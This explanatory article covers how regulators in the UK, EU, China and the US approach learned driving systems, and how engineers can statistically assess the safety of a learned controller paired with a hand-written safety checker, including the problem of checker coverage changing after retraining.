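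The United Kingdom also asked whether regulators could approve a driving system separately from the car, as they do with tyres and lamps. This question matters for suppliers such as NVIDIA and Wayve, and separate approval would avoid repeating the same assessment for every model of car. In its paper, however, the UK warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. If one company supplied the learned driver and another the checker, for instance, neither might have evidence of how often the two systems fail together.

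### Europe, China and the United States

The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles set performance requirements and tests. They also require the manufacturer to show in documents that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

China is adding more detailed requirements to the global rules, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Its mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, appeared on 30 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and all types from July 2028.

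If the person in a Level 3 car does not take over when asked, the Chinese standard requires the car to perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre and to be able to change lanes during it, so a stored stop is not enough. This does not by itself require a separate checker, because the primary controller could carry out the manoeuvre if it is still working.

The United States voted for the global rules, but the vote did not make them US law. Federal guidance on automated driving is voluntary. In an earlier version, NHTSA encouraged companies to publish their own safety assessments. The agency is now updating the guidance and will accept comments until at least July 2027. Its proposed topics include safety cases, remote assistance and what a car should do after a crash.

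No federal rule requires a developer to submit a safety case or add a checker before putting a learned driving system on the road. NHTSA can act when a defect appears, as it did over how Waymo's vehicles behaved around school buses, and states can set their own conditions.

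## How can the safety of the pair be measured?

A car with a checker has an accident when the primary controller creates a dangerous situation and the checker fails to resolve it. If the checker causes no accidents of its own, then

accident rate = rate of dangerous situations × (1 − coverage)

This formula makes a checker attractive to anyone who must prove that a car is safe. Suppose the primary controller alone would cause a serious accident once in 10,000 hours, and the checker prevents 99.9% of these accidents, so the car has one in 10 million hours. To show this directly with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 30 million hours of driving without a serious accident. Testing the parts separately looks far easier. The controller would need about 30,000 hours without a serious accident, and the checker would need to handle about 3,000 dangerous situations without a failure. A simulator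 can supply these situations.

The calculation also appears to survive retraining. If the checker hasn't changed, engineers could reuse its coverage and measure only the new controller.

### The miles that direct testing needs

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove their safety by road testing alone. Human drivers in the United States have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If F is the chance of a fatal failure in one mile and C is the required confidence, the number of failure-free miles is

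n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

Showing with 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as people requires 275 million miles of driving. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is a minimum, because it assumes nobody dies during the test. One death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would support a similar claim about the injury rate.

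By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, almost the 275 million that the calculation requires. But Waymo's total combines miles from several software and hardware releases, while the calculation applies to a car that stays the same. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a meaningful comparison of fatal crashes. A fleet that covered 5 million miles a week would need more than a year to reach 275 million, and its software could not change during that time.

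### A safer controller in a less safe car

The shortcut for retrained controllers works only if coverage stays the same when the controller changes. Terrosi and colleagues tested this condition in the CARLA simulator. They trained an end-to-end controller by reinforcement learning and saved it at five stages. The checker, which stayed the same throughout, was a hand-written program that detected obstacles by lidar, estimated their relative speed from two successive scans and braked if the car came too close.

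At each stage, the controller drove 150 routes at four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each combination, for a total of 2,400 scenarios. The default level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The other levels had twice as many pedestrians, twice as many vehicles, or both. The table gives the results at the default level.

| Training stage | Crashes per km without the checker | Coverage | Crashes per km with the checker |
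|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the controller's own crash rate fell by 42%. But coverage fell too, so the complete car's crash rate, averaged over the four traffic levels, rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. That is 63% higher than the 0.107 an engineer would have predicted by assuming that coverage had stayed at its stage 2 level.

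The effect was largest with twice as many vehicles. At that level, the stage 5 controller had 26% fewer crashes than the stage 2 controller when each drove alone, but 18% more when each drove with the checker. In the two traffic levels with extra vehicles, false alarms also doubled between stages 1 and 5, from 0.4% to 0.8% of time steps.

The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in real cars. The controller was very immature, and even at stage 5 it crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres on its own. All five versions came from one training run. The set-up also let the checker prevent crashes but never cause them, so the results leave out rear-end collisions after needless braking.

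Terrosi and colleagues give no margins of error. Each coverage figure in the table comes from at most 600 crashes, so the 4% rise in the complete car's crash rate at the default level could easily be due to chance. The drop in coverage is probably too large to be due to chance, and it appeared at all four traffic levels. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a more mature controller.

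### Why coverage depends on the controller

A checker handles some kinds of danger better than others, so its coverage depends on which kinds the controller creates. If hᵢ is the rate of one kind of dangerous situation and cᵢ is the checker's coverage for that kind, then

accident rate = Σ hᵢ(1 − cᵢ)

In the invented example below, the checker prevents 90% of collisions with obstacles ahead but only 20% of collisions with vehicles from the side.

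| Per 100,000 hours | Old controller | Retrained controller |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations with an obstacle ahead | 80 | 20 |
| Dangerous situations with a vehicle from the side | 20 | 30 |
| Total dangerous situations | 100 | 50 |
| Accidents with the checker | 24 | 26 |
| Overall coverage | 76% | 48% |

Retraining has halved the number of dangerous situations, but the car has more accidents. The checker is as good as before at each kind of danger, but it now gets fewer easy cases.

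Lower coverage does not always make the car less safe. If retraining had left the side collisions at 20, coverage would still have fallen, to 55%, but the car would have had only 18 accidents. The accident rate can rise only if the new controller creates more of some kind of danger that the checker handles badly. Unless the rise in Terrosi and colleagues' experiment was due to chance, the stage 5 controller must therefore have been worse than the stage 2 controller in some situations. They do not report which ones.

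Engineers could measure coverage separately for each kind of danger. If the categories were narrow enough, those figures would remain valid after retraining, and engineers would only need to remeasure how often each kind occurs. This is better than a single coverage figure, but it works only for kinds of danger that engineers have already identified.

The dependence on the controller also removes most of the saving in test time. To establish 99.9% coverage for a particular controller, engineers need about 3,000 dangerous situations that this controller creates. If it creates one in 10,000 hours, collecting them on the road takes 30 million hours, as long as testing the complete car directly. Measuring coverage separately saves time only if the situations come from another source, such as a simulator, a test track or an older version of the software. The result then depends on whether those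 situations resemble the ones the current version will create.

Crashes between human drivers are a poor substitute for the controller's own mistakes in testing a checker. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated them, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging evidence about the whole system, but it reveals little about a checker's coverage, because Waymo's software makes different mistakes from the people in those crashes.

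*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) divides the accident rate in another way. The model starts with hazards outside the car, such as a vehicle ahead that brakes. The car may detect the hazard in time, detect it late or overlook it, and some hazards resolve themselves even if the car does nothing. Ordinary driving data can supply many of the inputs. For example, Popov and colleagues counted how often vehicles in recorded traffic braked at 2 m/s² or more, with separate figures for intersections and for speeds above 15 m/s. Engineers would still have to estimate how often their own car overlooks a hazard, and repeat that estimate after retraining its perception.

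### Was the braking necessary?

To calculate coverage, engineers have to count the accidents the checker prevented. To tell these from false alarms, they have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

A simulator allows a direct comparison of the controller with and without the checker. Terrosi and colleagues first let the controller drive without the checker and recorded every action. They then replayed the same run with the checker switched on. They recorded the checker's alerts throughout the replay but let it brake only in the last 2 seconds before the crash, because an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never reached the place where it had crashed. They counted a success if the car then avoided the crash.

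They chose 2 seconds based on the car's top speed of 50 km/h and the time it needed to react and brake. They counted any alert more than 2 seconds before a crash as a false alarm, even if it concerned the object that the car went on to hit, so the experiment may overstate the number of false alarms.

Nobody can rerun an event on a real street to see what would have happened without an intervention. Salako and Muhammad describe how Waymo researchers instead constructed the path that the car would have followed and modelled how other road users might have responded. The answer can depend heavily on that model. Suppose the checker brakes for a pedestrian walking towards the kerb, and the pedestrian stops. The recording doesn't show whether the pedestrian would have stopped anyway, which would make the braking a false alarm, or stopped only because the car slowed down, in which case the checker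 may have prevented a death.

Suppose a checker brakes 100 times and fails to prevent another 10 accidents. If 90 of the interventions were necessary according to one model of pedestrian behaviour, coverage is 90% and there were 10 false alarms. If only 40 were necessary according to another model, coverage is 80% and there were 60 false alarms. Engineers should therefore report results for several plausible models.

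Developers can avoid part of the problem by running the checker in shadow mode, in which it records its verdicts but does not brake, so it can't change what happens next. But a car on a public road still needs a person or another system to prevent accidents, and whenever either intervenes, analysts have to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

Coverage also leaves out accidents that the checker causes. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three broader measures. Safety gain compares the system's safety with and without the checker, and is negative if the checker makes the system less safe. Residual hazard compares the checked system with an ideal one, and availability cost measures how much useful operation the checker prevents.

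### Confidence from a record with few failures

Even if engineers have classified every decision correctly and found no errors, they still have to work out how much confidence this justifies. In the classical statistical approach, which Kalra and Paddock use, 95% confidence means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. In the Bayesian approach, it means there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the limit.

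A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. The test results then change these probabilities. The prior matters a great deal when the test produces few or no failures, because the data can't correct an overly optimistic one.

With conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor does not have to choose a complete prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a target. Of the many priors that fit this statement, the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test, so any of the others would give at least as much.

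Let θ be the initial confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a target ε. The assessor wants to claim that the rate is below a less demanding limit, p. In the worst case, the system either only just meets the target or is only just worse than the limit, because these two possibilities are the hardest to tell apart. After n decisions without a failure, the confidence is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

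Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a checker makes at most one error in a million decisions, and wants 95% confidence that it makes fewer than one in 100,000. The assessor then needs to see about 83,000 error-free decisions, compared with about 300,000 under the classical calculation. If the assessor starts only 50% confident, the number rises to about 327,000.

The result therefore depends heavily on the initial confidence, which the assessor has to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come from verifying the car's simpler safety systems. This favours a small checker that engineers can verify, such as the 32-line lidar check. An assessor would find it much harder to justify 90% confidence in a learned checker before testing.

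### Four errors in 50,000 decisions

Salako and Muhammad examined what happens when a log doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed hazards. Their example is an invented log of 50,000 decisions by one version of a checker under one set of conditions, such as urban intersections with traffic lights on dry days. It contains two false alarms and two missed hazards.

If the log recorded only four errors, the error rate would still be 8 in 100,000, but the checker might have missed no hazards or four. A simple classical calculation shows the difference. With 95% confidence, the chance of a missed hazard per decision is below

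- 6 in 100,000 if all four errors were false alarms
- 13 in 100,000 if two were missed hazards
- 18 in 100,000 if all four were missed hazards.

An assessor with such a log might treat all errors alike and rely on the conservative method to allow for the missing detail. Salako and Muhammad show that this can produce too much confidence. The detailed and undetailed records lead to the same result when there are no errors, but the results can be completely different after a single error.

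Suppose the assessor knows only that the checker's total error rate can't be zero. A very good checker might then occasionally miss a hazard but never raise a false alarm. A single false alarm rules out that kind of checker. In the worst case, the assessor considered no other kind of good checker possible, so confidence falls to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it. If the log records only "one error", without its type, a good checker of that kind could still have made it, so the less detailed record leaves the assessor with some confidence.

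The result is less extreme if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of error. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, a checker makes about 900 billion decisions without an error and then makes an error. With detailed records, the assessor needs to see about 10 trillion more error-free decisions to regain the lost confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as with undetailed records. At ten decisions a second, that is about 280 million hours instead of 280,000. These numbers follow from an illustrative target of about one error in 10 billion decisions, not from a real car.

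If a log counts errors without recording their types, an assessor can repeat the calculation for every possible combination of types and use the lowest confidence that results. With four errors, there are five combinations, from no missed hazards to four. Recording the type of each error is better, because the worst combination may leave no confidence.

The calculations also assume that decisions are independent, although a checker's consecutive decisions use nearly the same data. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for doubt about this assumption, the worst-case confidence rose at first as the error-free record grew, then fell towards zero. A long run without errors can result from easy conditions as well as from a good checker. A million decisions on a quiet motorway are therefore weaker evidence than a million spread over many kinds of road and weather.

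Even a sound result covers only the checker's errors per decision. Salako and Muhammad do not convert it into accidents per hour, which would also require knowing how often dangerous situations occur and how often the fallback succeeds.

### What carries over after an update?

These results apply to one version of the software. Reusing all the earlier evidence after each update would be unsafe, but some of it is worth keeping because much of the car's behaviour may stay the same.

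Zhao and colleagues extend the conservative method to systems that have changed by considering the failure rates before and after the change together. The assessor states how confident they are that the new rate is no higher than the old one. The old driving record then counts as evidence for the changed system, though weaker evidence than new driving would provide. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) develops this approach for vehicles that engineers believe they have improved.

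Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how much old evidence counts when a car's surroundings change. In their example, an assessor wants to use a car's winter driving in a city to support a claim about the summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace only about 120 summer ones.

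With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence is 84.4% without any winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 winter scenarios. Adding more winter scenarios then makes little difference, because the assessor's initial assumptions limit how much the earlier winter evidence can contribute.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the software fixed and leave updates to future work. An update is harder to assess than a change of season because weather records can't show that the new software is at least as good as the old. Better test results for the controller alone aren't enough either. In Terrosi and colleagues' experiment, an engineer who relied on them would have applied evidence from stage 2 to a less safe car.

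Zhao and colleagues mention that the car's failure rate could arguably be treated as constant through small updates, because its simpler safety systems, rather than the learned controller, keep the rate low. They call this only a first approximation, since a changed controller gives those systems different failures to handle.

The assessor's confidence should therefore come from tests of the complete pair. Engineers can run the old and new controllers through the same scenarios with the checker and fallback active, then compare the accidents. This comparison revealed the problem in Terrosi and colleagues' simulation, where crashes were frequent. With a mature controller, the same test might detect a deterioration only if it was large, because both versions would have few accidents or none.

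Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose introducing a new type of vehicle in stages, so that safe operation on a small scale supports the next expansion. As a simplified example, suppose engineers are 90% sure that a new version will practically never cause a serious accident, but have no idea how often it will if they are wrong. At the start, the chance of an accident in the first 100,000 hours could be as high as 10%. If the vehicles complete those hours safely, the chance of an accident in the next 100,000 is at most 2.6%, because an accident rate high enough to make one likely in that time would probably have led to one already.

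Expanding faster increases the risk. If the next stage is a million hours instead of 100,000, the limit rises to 7.3%. A developer who applied this to retraining would have to start each major update in a few cars and leave the rest on the old version until the new one had built up its own record.
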